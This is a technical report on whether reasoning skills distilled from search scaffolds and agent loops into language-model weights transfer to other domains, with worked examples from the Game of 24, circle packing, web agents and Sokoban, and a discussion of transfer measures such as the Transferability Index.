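# Whether skills distilled from narrow scaffolds transfer to other domains

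## Scaffolds, distillation and the question of transfer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model can solve many more problems when a program calls it repeatedly, records its answers and uses them to choose the next call. Such a program is called a scaffold or harness. Some scaffolds only sample a hundred answers and pick the most frequent. Others search through a tree of partial solutions, or run an agent loop, in which the model writes commands, a computer executes them and the results go back into the model's input. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a harness as any algorithm that can call the model, and treats the model and harness together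 as a teacher from which a second model, the student, can learn.

Distillation trains a model's weights on the output of a stronger or more compute-intensive process. That process can be a larger model, but here it is mostly the same model inside a scaffold. The aim is for the model to do in one attempt what used to take dozens of calls, although a student of the same size often recovers only part of the gain. The training problems come from particular fields, such as competition mathematics, programming exercises or office tasks on a simulated computer. The question of transfer is whether a model trained on solutions from one field also improves in fields that this training didn't cover.

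### One puzzle, from failure to training data

The Game of 24 gives the player four whole numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that uses each exactly once and equals 24. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) includes a language model's attempt with 4, 8, 9 and 13. The model began with 8 + 13 = 21, continued with 4 − 9 = −5, and finished with 21 − (−5) = 26. It could not win after the first step, because no arithmetic on the remaining 4, 9 and 21 gives 24 and the format did not allow it to go back.

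Early mistakes of this kind are common in the game. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave 100 fairly hard puzzles to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Only 4% of its step-by-step attempts succeeded, and about 60% were beyond rescue after the first step. Their scaffold breaks the game into its three arithmetic steps. At each step it asks the model to propose several next moves, then to judge three times for each whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24 ("sure", "maybe" or "impossible"). It keeps the five candidates with the best verdicts. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, and 45% when the scaffold kept only one candidate per step. Repeated sampling did worse for the compute it used, with at least one correct answer in a hundred independent attempts for 49% of puzzles. A depth-first version, used on crosswords, follows the most promising branch until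 the verdict turns bad, then returns to the previous state and tries the next branch.

To make 24 from 4, 8, 9 and 13, a tree search found 13 − 9 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16, then 16 + 8 = 24. Another search on the same puzzle returned (9 + 3) / 4 × 8, which equals 24 but uses a 3 that wasn't one of the given numbers. So a checker for this game has to check which numbers were used as well as the total.

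The correct solution, three short lines of text, can now serve as training data, either alone or with the search that led to it. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) shows both forms for a related puzzle (reach 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22). The first is just the path to the answer. The second is the complete record of a depth-first search, which starts with 96 − 78 = 18, tries 22 − 11 = 11 and has to backtrack. A full record of one attempt, with its reasoning, actions, tool results and answer, is called a trajectory.

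*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of what retraining achieves. The study tested Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a seven-billion-weight language model for mathematics, on Countdown, a version of the game in which the target can be any number. Before training, the model's pass@1 (the share of puzzles it solves in a single attempt, averaged over repeated samples) was 5.6%. With a tree-search scaffold, it solved 25% of the thousand test puzzles in 90 minutes of computing. After training on solution paths, it reached a pass@1 of 53.5% without a scaffold, in under four minutes.

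The best training paths behind that figure came from ordinary search programs, which contain no language model and can check every result exactly. When the model trained only on its own correct attempts, pass@1 was about 32%, still a large gain and still above the tree search. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from the results of search, and that a good part of the benefit came from search programs that were better than the model in its scaffold.

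### Two ways into the weights

The simpler way is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The solution text is the target, and the training procedure goes through it token by token, shifting the weights so that each token becomes more probable after the puzzle and the tokens before it. In symbols, it minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the puzzle and yₜ the t-th token of the solution. Nothing in the formula depends on where the solution came from, so a person, a larger model or a search program can supply it. Ni and colleagues added a small second term that makes failed paths less probable, since failures outnumbered successes in their data by between 5 and 400 to one. It usually helped by a few points at most, much less than better solutions did.

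Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards uses a program to score a model's attempts, so it doesn't need solutions in advance. For example, the program gives 1 if an arithmetic expression uses 4, 8, 9 and 13 once each and equals 24, and 0 otherwise. The procedure samples a group of attempts from the current model, scores each one, changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely, and repeats with the updated model.

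A program that calls a model many times and keeps the answers that pass a check is already a scaffold, and about the simplest kind of search, even without a tree or an agent loop. Training the model on those answers therefore counts as distilling a scaffold. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, describe expert iteration, which alternates between a search that produces better answers than the model gives unaided and supervised training on those answers. In their simplest variant, the search samples 96 solutions per problem and discards those with a wrong final answer. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) groups this filter with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose network learned from the moves selected by its own tree search. Ni and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate its own correct attempts follows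 the same gradient as a basic RL method with a reward of 0 or 1. The match can fail when the solutions come from a search whose output is written quite differently from the model's own.

Selecting solutions only by their final answer also distils flawed reasoning. Uesato and colleagues used this kind of filtering to cut a 70-billion-parameter model's error rate on school word problems from 41.5% to 23.5%, with majority voting among samples both before and after training. Human raters then found a wrong step in about 20% of the solutions whose final answer was right, compared with 11% for a model trained to imitate solutions written by people.

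The RL update commonly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the puzzle and two of them reach 24. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. (Using the sample standard deviation instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's score. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful attempts and lowers it for those in the other six. To keep the update small, a clip removes the incentive to move any token's probability far from its old value, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

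If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its score would have been +2.65, so rare successes on hard problems affect training most, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. If all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean, every score would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the puzzle. Plain sampling therefore has to find a solution occasionally. More elaborate scaffolds can reach solutions that it misses, but they do not always supply better data. On the Game of 24, Ni and colleagues solved 93% of the training puzzles by collecting hundreds of plain samples for each, against 69% with the model's own tree searches. The model reached 28.2% on the test set after training on the samples and 15.2% after training on the search paths.

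In the notation of *DeepSeekMath*, imitation and GRPO differ only in where the text comes from and how much weight each token gets. Imitation uses given text and weights every token 1, while GRPO uses the model's own text and weights each token by the score just described. The source of the text matters because a weak student soon reaches positions its teacher never visited, where imitated solutions offer no guidance. This difference is also the usual reason people expect RL to transfer better to new tasks, but the experimental evidence is mixed.

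### Trained problems, similar problems, other problems

If a retrained model can solve a puzzle from its training set, such as 4, 8, 9 and 13, but few others, it may simply have memorised the answer. Ni and colleagues' retrained model also solved new puzzles of the same kind. It solved Countdown puzzles whose targets were absent from the training set. They had also kept 24 out of the training targets, and the model's pass@1 on the Game of 24 rose from 6% to 29.7%. This is real generalisation, but only to similar puzzles, with four numbers, the same operations and the same way of checking.

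In this report, a domain is a family of tasks with a common subject and a common way of checking answers, so Countdown and the Game of 24 belong to one domain. Transfer is a gain over the base model, meaning the model before the training under study, on tasks from a domain absent from that training. The domain need not be new to the base model, which has usually already read a great deal of mathematics, code and other text. Forgetting is a loss relative to the base model on tasks outside the training domain. Papers define domains differently. *DeepSeekMath* trained on two sets of mathematics problems and counts all other mathematics benchmarks as "out-of-domain", including one of Chinese school problems on which the score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. Under the definition used here, that gain is within the training domain.

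The same training data can produce transfer in one model and forgetting in another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on BoxNet, a task from a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for Qwen3-14B-Base but fell for Gemma-3-12B-IT.

Transfer to other domains matters most when search and retraining alternate, because a better model searches better and its solutions can train a still better model. If the gains stay within the domain, repeating this loop produces a very strong solver of puzzles or competition mathematics, and each further field needs its own problems and its own checker. Some fields have no checker; for example, no program can score the choice of a research question. If the gains do carry over, a loop run only where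 answers are easy to check would also improve the model where they are hard to check, and the model's range would widen with every round.

The loop can also stall if fine-tuning makes the model worse at tree search. Ni and colleagues found that fine-tuning on solution paths at the learning rate Qwen's developers had used left the model almost useless inside a tree search, so the next round would not have started with a better searcher. A much smaller learning rate prevented most of the damage, but the model's single attempts improved less.

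### How direct the evidence is

Most controlled studies of transfer do not train on the products of elaborate search. In a typical study, Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per problem, with no tree search or tools, and used 40,000 correct solutions from a larger Qwen model for imitation training. These results are still relevant to scaffolds, because sampling solutions and checking them is itself a form of search. But they leave open whether a model would learn something from a long tree search or an agent's week-long log that it would not learn from filtered samples.

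Research on scaffolds has mostly not studied whether distilled skills transfer. It optimises the program around a frozen model and, as *CoTrace* (2026) notes, does not examine how useful the resulting trajectories are for training. Few works train a harness's gains into the model's weights, and most of those are from 2026. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), for example, one model kept the gains from three optimised harnesses after they were removed. The harnesses were for spreadsheets, tasks across several applications and planning chemical syntheses. All three domains were in the model's training, so the result is evidence of retention but does not test transfer.

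The closest to a direct test is *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026). They trained game-playing networks on four board games, ran a tree search of 50 simulations at each position, and had a program turn each search into text: the preferred move, an alternative and the likely reply. They then trained language models on these records and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1 to 36.6, a clear case of transfer from games to mathematics. A control model trained on the moves of a simple rule-following program, without search, reached 33.9, so search accounts for under a quarter of the gain. Other models gained little. Qwen3-8B went from 48.3 to 51.4 with its long reasoning mode off and stayed at about 75 with it on, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2. Qwen3-4B-Base, the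 only model with a large gain, was also the only one without instruction training. Some of its gain may come from practice in setting out an answer in the required form, which the rule-following program's examples provide just as well.

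## What is learned from a found solution: the answer, the method or the way of working

The small model that improved at mathematics after training on board-game records had mostly learned something other than how to search. A found solution can teach several things at once, and some could transfer to other domains further than others.

A packing problem helps to separate the answer, the method and the way of working. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. It has become a standard test of program search, in which a language model writes programs and a checker scores their output. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reached a sum of 2.635983085, the highest among published methods at the time. Their scaffold is very simple. In each round, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b,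 with its weights frozen, receives the best program so far and writes 512 edited versions. The checker runs them all, and the best one replaces the old program if it scores at least as well. The scaffold reached the record in round 14, after about 7,000 programs and four and a half hours on eight graphics processors.

### Four things one packing could teach

Suppose the winning program uses local search with restarts. It scatters the circles, shifts and grows them as long as the sum rises, then starts again from a new scatter. Training on this result could teach a model any of the following.

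| What the model learns | In the packing problem | What transfer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The construction | 26 centres and 26 radii, 78 numbers in all | Very little, at most a starting point for a nearly identical packing |
| The program | The code that computes those numbers | The same code, slightly changed, packs 27 circles or fills a rectangle |
| The technique | Local search with restarts | The model writes such a search for a different optimisation problem without a hint |
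| The way of working | Propose a program, measure it, revise the best one | The model works like this on tasks unlike packing, such as tracing a fault in software |

In Beck and colleagues' system, the way of working is in a few lines of ordinary code outside the model. The code keeps the best program and discards the others, while the model only writes one edit at a time. Training on the winning program alone would therefore give a student no example of measuring and revising. To learn that, the student would need the whole sequence of rounds, including the failures, and would have to learn to produce such a sequence without the code.

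A good way of working does not make up for missing knowledge. Beck and colleagues repeated the search with the hints and starting code removed from the prompt, leaving only the function's signature and the scoring code. The search reached the same best score on circle packing, but its results became much worse on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, which asks how small the largest overlap between a function and its complement can be. The loop of proposing, measuring and revising was the same in both cases.

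Real programs do not always fit one row of the table. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program search that fills grids with ones and zeros. The search tries to place as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine of their intersections. The maximum number of ones for a given grid size is a Zarankiewicz number. The search settled three of these numbers for the first time, including 116 for an 11-by-21 grid, and matched four known values.

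Of the seven programs behind these results, two do little more than print a finished grid. They contain a construction and are useless on a grid one column wider. Two others build the grid from shifted copies of a pattern, a technique that suits only grids with that structure. The remaining three remove some 1s at random, then greedily put 1s back while checking the rule.

This last approach looks like the most general, but the three programs start from a complete grid written into the code. Their success may come from the repair procedure, the stored grid or both. Running them from a random start or on a new grid size could show which. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the procedure may extend to other sizes, but leave testing this to future work. They ran a separate search for each of 51 grid sizes, starting each time from a program that outputs a sparsely filled grid. A model trained on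 all seven programs would get a repair procedure from some of them and little except digits to memorise from others.

A construction or a program can also be reused without training. *TurboEvolve*, by Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), starts a search from programs saved from earlier runs. It groups them by similarity so that different parts of the search begin from different kinds of solution, and the model's weights never change. A saved file can provide most of the benefit of memorising an answer, so training is worthwhile only if it provides something more.

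### Training on the problem under search

Some systems change the model's weights while they search. EvoTune applies reinforcement learning to the solutions from its evolutionary search, and TTT-Discover trains the model on the experience collected so far. In both, the training data come from the same problem the system is trying to solve. TTT-Discover has the best published value that Beck and colleagues list for the Erdős problem, 0.380876, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, reached 0.380923 without updating weights, and Beck and colleagues reached 0.380882 with a frozen gpt-oss-20b. TTT-Discover used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, so its small lead may come from the model's size as easily as from the training.

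Beck and colleagues also compared training with no training in one set-up. They made 64 copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, had each copy write programs, and moved the original weights towards the changes that scored well. This method, known as evolution strategies, raised the programs' average score on circle packing but lowered the best score. With this method, the best score was highest at a learning rate of zero, which leaves the random changes but no learning. Repeated sampling from the original model did better still, and sampling edits to the best program so far did best.

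The reason is that an update that raises the average favours safe programs that resemble one another, whereas a search needs only one exceptional program. A variant that scored each copy by the best of its eight programs was closer to the aim of search, but it did not help on the Erdős problem either. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, all the methods performed about equally. These results concern one training method and do not rule out that the reinforcement learning in TTT-Discover works better.

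A higher average still means that the model learned something about circle packing. The comparison does not test whether it learned anything about other problems, because each of the three problems had its own model. Record scores do not test this either, since a value such as 0.380876 describes one solution to one problem. A test of transfer would use the final weights from the Erdős search to pack circles and compare the results with those from the original weights at the same number of samples.

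### Remembering a repair and learning to repair

The same question arises on a larger scale in agent tasks. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) let a software agent attempt the same task several times, with the log of its earlier attempts in the prompt. A log typically contains more than 80,000 tokens of commands, file edits, test results and feedback. The model solved 76.4% of 749 software tasks in a single attempt with the log in the prompt, compared with 5.3% without it. Gou and colleagues then asked how much of this gain could be trained into the model's weights.

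Plain imitation of the logs brought the score only to 8.0%. The paper's own method, Experience Distillation, reached 51.4%, or 65% of the gain from the log. It uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher is given a condensed version of the log and a point in a recorded attempt, and writes the decision it would now take there. The student is given only the history up to that point and is trained to write the same decision. Training minimises the same loss as plain imitation, but the target is the teacher's improved decision instead of the agent's original one, which may have been a mistake. The agent never carries out the teacher's decisions, so the method needs no further runs. Standard reinforcement learning reached 17.7% on these tasks with 9.6 times as many attempts.

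However, the logs came from these same 749 tasks and include a successful attempt at each one. The 51.4% therefore mainly measures how much of a known repair the weights can store. This is useful for an agent that will meet the same failure again, but it is learning at the level of the answer or the program.

One of the failed variants fits this reading. In it, the student played text-adventure games without the log while the teacher corrected the student's output token by token. The variant recovered 9.1% of the log's benefit on one game and 0.4% on another, against 97% and 98% for the standard method. Gou and colleagues suspect that a student without the log rarely reaches the good decisions, so the teacher has no chance to reinforce them. This would make sense if a log mostly supplies facts about one game, such as which command works in which room.

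Gou and colleagues also tested the model on 494 software tasks that were not used in training. The share solved in one attempt rose from 4.62% to 8.84%, and the share solved at least once in five attempts rose from 20.39% to 26.13%. The single-attempt gain was about four points, compared with 46 points on the trained tasks. It was almost the same for 278 tasks from unfamiliar code repositories (4.72% to 8.87%) as for 216 new kinds of task in familiar ones (4.49% to 8.80%), so familiarity with a particular code base explains little of it. The model seems to have learned something more general about repairing software or using the agent's tools. The trained model was compared only with the untrained one, so plain imitation or reinforcement learning might have produced a similar gain. All 494 tasks are software engineering, so the test shows generalisation only within that domain.

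### Methods for websites and robots

A method is more general than an answer because it has slots for whatever changes from one task to the next. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that writes down such methods for agents that operate websites. The agent, a model with seven billion weights that reads text and screenshots, first attempts a set of tasks. The system groups successful attempts with similar instructions, and a stronger model turns each group into one function with parameters, such as a filter that takes a query, a sort order and a maximum price. A function enters the library only if it also works on a held-out example from its group. Later functions can call earlier ones, and the system regularly merges duplicates and deletes functions the agent no longer uses.

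The system then fine-tunes the agent on its successful attempts, each preceded by a list of the functions the agent used. The agent also learns to predict which function comes next. The whole cycle runs five times.

The test on unfamiliar sites uses Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites in 12 categories. Nine categories supplied the training tasks, and three were used only for testing: jobs and careers, travel and transportation, and government and services. The full system solved 43.5% of the test tasks. With only the function library and no fine-tuning, it solved 34.0%. The best prompting method without a memory or a library solved 18.1% with the same underlying model.

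The 9.5-point difference is evidence that training helped on new categories of website, but it doesn't isolate what the weights learned. The agent still has the library during the test, and He and colleagues give no score for the fine-tuned model without it. Fine-tuning also changes the library, because a better agent solves harder tasks, which supply new functions.

On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, the full system solved 42.7%. He and colleagues do not state a split between training and test tasks, so this figure may include tasks the agent had practised, but it is still useful for comparing kinds of training data. Using the library without fine-tuning gave 34.7%. Fine-tuning on the successful attempts, written out as individual clicks and keystrokes, gave 38.6%. Fine-tuning on the same attempts with the function names and the extra prediction task gave 42.7%.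 Teaching the agent when to use which method thus added about four points beyond what it gained from imitating the actions.

The methods transfer better between similar sites. He and colleagues trained their system on one site at a time and tested it on others, and it solved 35.9% of tasks on average over 30 pairs of sites. SkillWeaver, an earlier system whose functions refer to elements in one site's page code, solved 16.6%. Training on the shopping site Amazon gave 38% on the job board ZipRecruiter, since users of both sites search, filter, select and confirm. Training on the code-hosting site GitHub, which works differently, gave only 27–31% elsewhere. He and colleagues conclude that their system reuses procedures and that transfer to a radically different site remains hard. They also report a loss of up to 1.2 points on some held-out tasks that the original model could solve.

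For robots, it is harder to establish that a method works. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), surveys agents that write and repair programs for robots and other machines. One of them, ASPIRE, inspects images and records from failed runs, repairs the program and saves the fix for later tasks in a library outside the model. Together, the recording tools and the library raised average success on an object-handling benchmark from 14% to 62%. The survey lists LMPC with a small group of systems that distil experience into the model's weights instead of storing it in a library.

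Li and colleagues argue that in both cases, distinguishing progress from regression requires five pieces of information that reports rarely state: the cost, the variance between runs, whether the agent could see the judge, how often the judge is wrong, and how simulation relates to the real robot. The judge's errors matter most for distillation. On one benchmark of handling tasks, the best of thirteen automatic judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and training on what such a judge accepts would teach some faulty methods.

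### Learning to search without the scaffold

To learn a way of working, the student has to run the whole loop by itself. Gai and colleagues tested this with language models of about 0.68 million weights each, small enough to train from scratch. One task was to write Dyck strings, sequences of 64 brackets of four kinds in which every opening bracket is matched by a closing one in the right order. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls.

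They put two kinds of search around the base model. In the first, the model proposes a step and a verifier estimates the chance that the model would finish correctly from there. If V(s) is that chance before the step and V(s, a) the chance after it, the scaffold takes the step back with probability

max(ε, 1 − V(s, a) / V(s)),

where ε is a small constant. A step that cuts the chance from 0.8 to 0.2 is thus undone three times out of four. The other scaffold, for Sokoban only, is A* search. It keeps a list of positions, always continues from the one with the smallest sum of moves made and estimated moves left, and considers only the two next moves that the model rates most likely.

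The students were the same size as the base model and learned from written records of these searches, including the verifier's scores and every backtrack. At test time they had neither scaffold nor verifier. Students trained from scratch on the records did worse than the base model, and those that started as copies of it performed about the same. The teachers did much better; with A* search, for example, the teacher solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

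Gai and colleagues then checked whether the training setup caused the gap. They varied the share of ordinary solutions mixed in with the search records from 0 to 100%, the number of records from 1,000 to 20,000, and the training time from 3,000 to 8,000 steps. They also changed the format of the records, the random seed and the mix of puzzles. The gap remained throughout. Adding ordinary solutions helped quickly up to a share of about 30%, but this only made up for the harm done by the search records and did not lift the student above the base model.

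Larger students did better. On Sokoban with the verifier-guided scaffold, the largest ones overtook the teacher. With A* search, the gap with the teacher shrank from 65 points to 13 as the student grew, but never closed. A simpler scaffold also helped. When the teacher responded to an error only by deleting the last four brackets and rewriting them, a student of the same size got 97% of ordinary strings right, against 99.6% for the teacher. The base model already got 94.7% right, though, so there was little to gain.

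The remaining remedy is a longer chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Gai and colleagues trained models on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, each time showing them only the first L steps of the calculation and then the answer. The unaided model matched the scaffold only when L was 19 or 20, and its performance jumped sharply between 18 and 19. It could do without the outside checker only by writing out almost the whole calculation.

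Gai and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for a pretrained model, using Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. Their scaffold is a tree of calls. Each call at the bottom attempts the problem, and each call above reads several solutions and writes a new one. With four branches per call and three levels of merging, the tree takes 85 calls and solves 43.6% of problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. Student models of the same size, trained to write the whole process in one output, levelled off near 36% and collapsed when the teacher's tree was three levels deep.

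Adjusting more of the student's weights added at most 2.2 points. A student with four billion weights outperformed the teacher, but that may be partly because the larger model was more capable before distillation, not because it learned the procedure better.

Records can also be too long for this kind of training. QED-Nano, a four-billion-weight model that writes Olympiad proofs, showed no clear improvement with trees of up to seven calls. A tree of 40 calls gave a clear improvement, but its full record was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the 262,000 that fit in the model's input.

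Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a student might be unable to absorb a search. The problem, called reachability, is to decide whether any route leads from a start s to a target t on a map of N places joined by one-way roads. The model in the scaffold only has to answer whether a road leads directly from one given place to another, which is a simple lookup. The scaffold keeps a list of the places reached so far, asks the model about roads leading out of the new ones, and stops when it finds no more places, after at most N² questions.

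The student has to answer from the whole map at once. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer (the type of network behind these language models) with a fixed number of layers can compute only what TC0 circuits can. These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, their size grows only polynomially with the length of the input, and their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority.

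A short chain of thought does not change this. For an input of length n and an alphabet of k symbols, there are only about (n + 1) to the power c·log₂ k possible chains of c·log₂(n + 1) symbols. That number is polynomial in n, so a single circuit can check all of them in parallel with two more layers.

The route question is as hard as any problem in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. If a student of this kind could answer it for every map, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NL. Most complexity theorists believe that they cannot, but nobody has proved it. If the theorists are right, no such student can reproduce the scaffold on all maps.

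The theorem explains the experiments less well than it may appear to. It concerns maps of unlimited size and rules out every student with a fixed number of layers, even one far larger than the base model. So it cannot explain why a student of several million weights succeeds on a five-by-five grid where one of 0.68 million fails. It also leaves out longer chains of thought, which can give a model more computing power, so it matters most in practice for models that answer at once or after brief reasoning.

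All these students learned only by imitation, and practice afterwards can add a good deal. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play games by trial and error, then turned their games into text without any reasoning. Language models imitated these texts and then practised with reinforcement learning. On Sudoku, their success rate rose from 0 to 0.29 after imitation and to 0.97 after practice. Wang and colleagues believe that imitation taught the rules and practice brought out abilities the model already had. A simpler possibility is that imitation produced enough successes for reinforcement learning to work with. The result does not test transfer, because the models were trained and tested on the same games. Wang and colleagues call these games "unseen" because they are unlike pretraining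 text.

### When the puzzles change slightly

Gai and colleagues also tested each student on a shifted version of its task. The shifted Sokoban puzzles tended to have longer solutions. The bracket strings followed the same rules, and only the bracket frequencies changed, making the rarest kind the most common. The table gives the share of valid strings for the simple scaffold that deletes four brackets and tries again. The students could also delete and rewrite, but they had to notice their own errors.

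| Bracket strings | Ordinary frequencies | Shifted frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, one pass | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Teacher with a perfect checker | 99.6% | 87.3% |
| Student, records from ordinary strings | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Student, a quarter of the records from shifted strings | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| Student, artificial errors added to the training data | 93.3% | 69.7% |

A model that had learned to undo a bracket whenever it breaks the rules should do so whichever bracket is common. But the student trained on ordinary strings did worse than the base model on shifted strings, and without the option of deleting, it got only 13.3% of them right. Adding shifted strings to the training data brought it slightly above the base model, but still about 20 points below the teacher. Training on artificially inserted errors worked at least as well as training on records of the teacher's real corrections,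 which suggests that little of the student's skill came from the search itself.

These shifts are far smaller than a change of domain, and models of 0.68 million weights may not be a good guide to models thousands of times larger. Size mattered within the study, where the largest students on Sokoban with the verifier-guided scaffold overtook the teacher on the longer puzzles too. A large enough student can therefore apply a search procedure at least to harder versions of the same puzzle.

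## How transfer and forgetting are measured

Gai and colleagues could compare ordinary and shifted puzzles directly because the same program scored both. Comparing across domains is harder because tests of mathematics, programming and conversation differ in difficulty and in what counts as a right answer, so a five-point gain on one is not equivalent to a five-point gain on another. Researchers therefore convert scores into a measure of gain, and their choice of measure can determine whether a model seems to have transferred anything.

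### Three measures of gain

Absolute gain is the score after training minus the score before, in percentage points. It doesn't reflect the starting score. A model that goes from 10% to 15% and one that goes from 80% to 85% both gain five points, but the first now solves 50% more problems than before, while the second makes 25% fewer errors.

Relative gain divides the absolute gain by the starting score, so the first model gains 50% and the second 6.25%. This measure hides how few problems may lie behind a large percentage. A rise from 0.5% to 1% is a relative gain of 100%, though on a test of 200 questions it amounts to one more right answer. A model that starts at 80% can never gain more than 25%, and for one that starts at zero the formula divides by zero. (Odds ratios, which some studies use instead, treat the top and the bottom of the scale alike.)

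The Transferability Index compares two relative gains. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, introduced it to measure how much of an improvement in mathematics carries over to a group of other tests:

index = 100 × (mean relative gain on the other tests) / (mean relative gain on the mathematics tests).

An index of 50 means that scores on the other tests rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores on the mathematics tests. Zero means no transfer, and a negative index means forgetting. Dividing by the mathematics gain makes lightly and heavily trained models comparable, but it hides the size of both gains. A model that barely improved at mathematics can have a very large index. A model that got worse at mathematics and everything else would have a positive index, because the two minus signs cancel.

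### An audit of public models

Huan and colleagues first applied the index to more than 20 openly available reasoning models, using twelve tests in three groups. The mathematics group has the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, along with MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The "other reasoning" group covers graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), multiple-choice planning problems (ACPBench) and exam questions for health professionals (HeadQA). The "non-reasoning" group covers conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions in ways a program can check (IFEval) and distinguishing factual from invented content (HaluEval).

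Training method separated the models fairly well on the non-reasoning tests. All nine imitation-trained models in the detailed results had a negative index, between −3.1 and −166.3, while five of the six RL-trained models had a positive one. The two groups overlapped on the other reasoning tests, where eight of the nine imitation models had an index between 13 and 148 and the RL models ranged from 10 to 263. The highest value in each group belongs to a model called General-Reasoner, whose training data also covered subjects such as chemistry and business, so those two values do not measure transfer from mathematics alone.

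The starting models also differed. Seven of the nine imitation models began as instruction-trained models, while all six RL models began as base models. An instruction-trained model starts with higher scores, so its scores can fall further. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scores 80.0% on IFEval and 64.6% on HaluEval with instruction training, but 47.4% and 17.2% without it.

In the audit, two models with similar non-reasoning indices had very different losses. LIMO-32B, an imitation model, has an index of −6.7, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, has a reported index of −6.8 (its scores actually give −8.3). LIMO-32B lost 3 points on IFEval and 6 on HaluEval, while DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 24 and 27. The indices are close because the RL model's large gains in mathematics, including a rise from 3.7% to 34.7% on AIME 2025, make its losses elsewhere count for less in the index.

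The second case is an RL-trained model with 1.5 billion weights and a non-reasoning index of 104.5, which suggests that mathematics training helped more outside mathematics than within it. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3% and its HaluEval score from 1.1% to 2.1%, while the other two scores fell slightly. The index is also 104.5 only if one excludes both AIME exams, on which the base model scored zero.

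### The same problems, two ways of training

The audit could not separate the effect of the training method from the effects of the data and the starting model, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights and no instruction training, using 47,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, they had the larger Qwen3-32B-Instruct write solutions and kept those with a correct final answer. They made one set with this teacher in thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, and another in non-thinking mode. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem and a reward for the correct final answer. Each training run took about 140 update steps. All scores are percentages.

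| Group | Test | Base | Imitation, thinking | Imitation, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| | MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| | ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
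| | HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| | MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| | IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| | HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL-trained model scored at least as well as the base model on all twelve tests. Huan and colleagues conclude that gains in mathematics from RL transfer to other tasks, while imitation often weakens the model's general abilities. These scores give some support to both claims, but not equally.

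### The index worked out by hand

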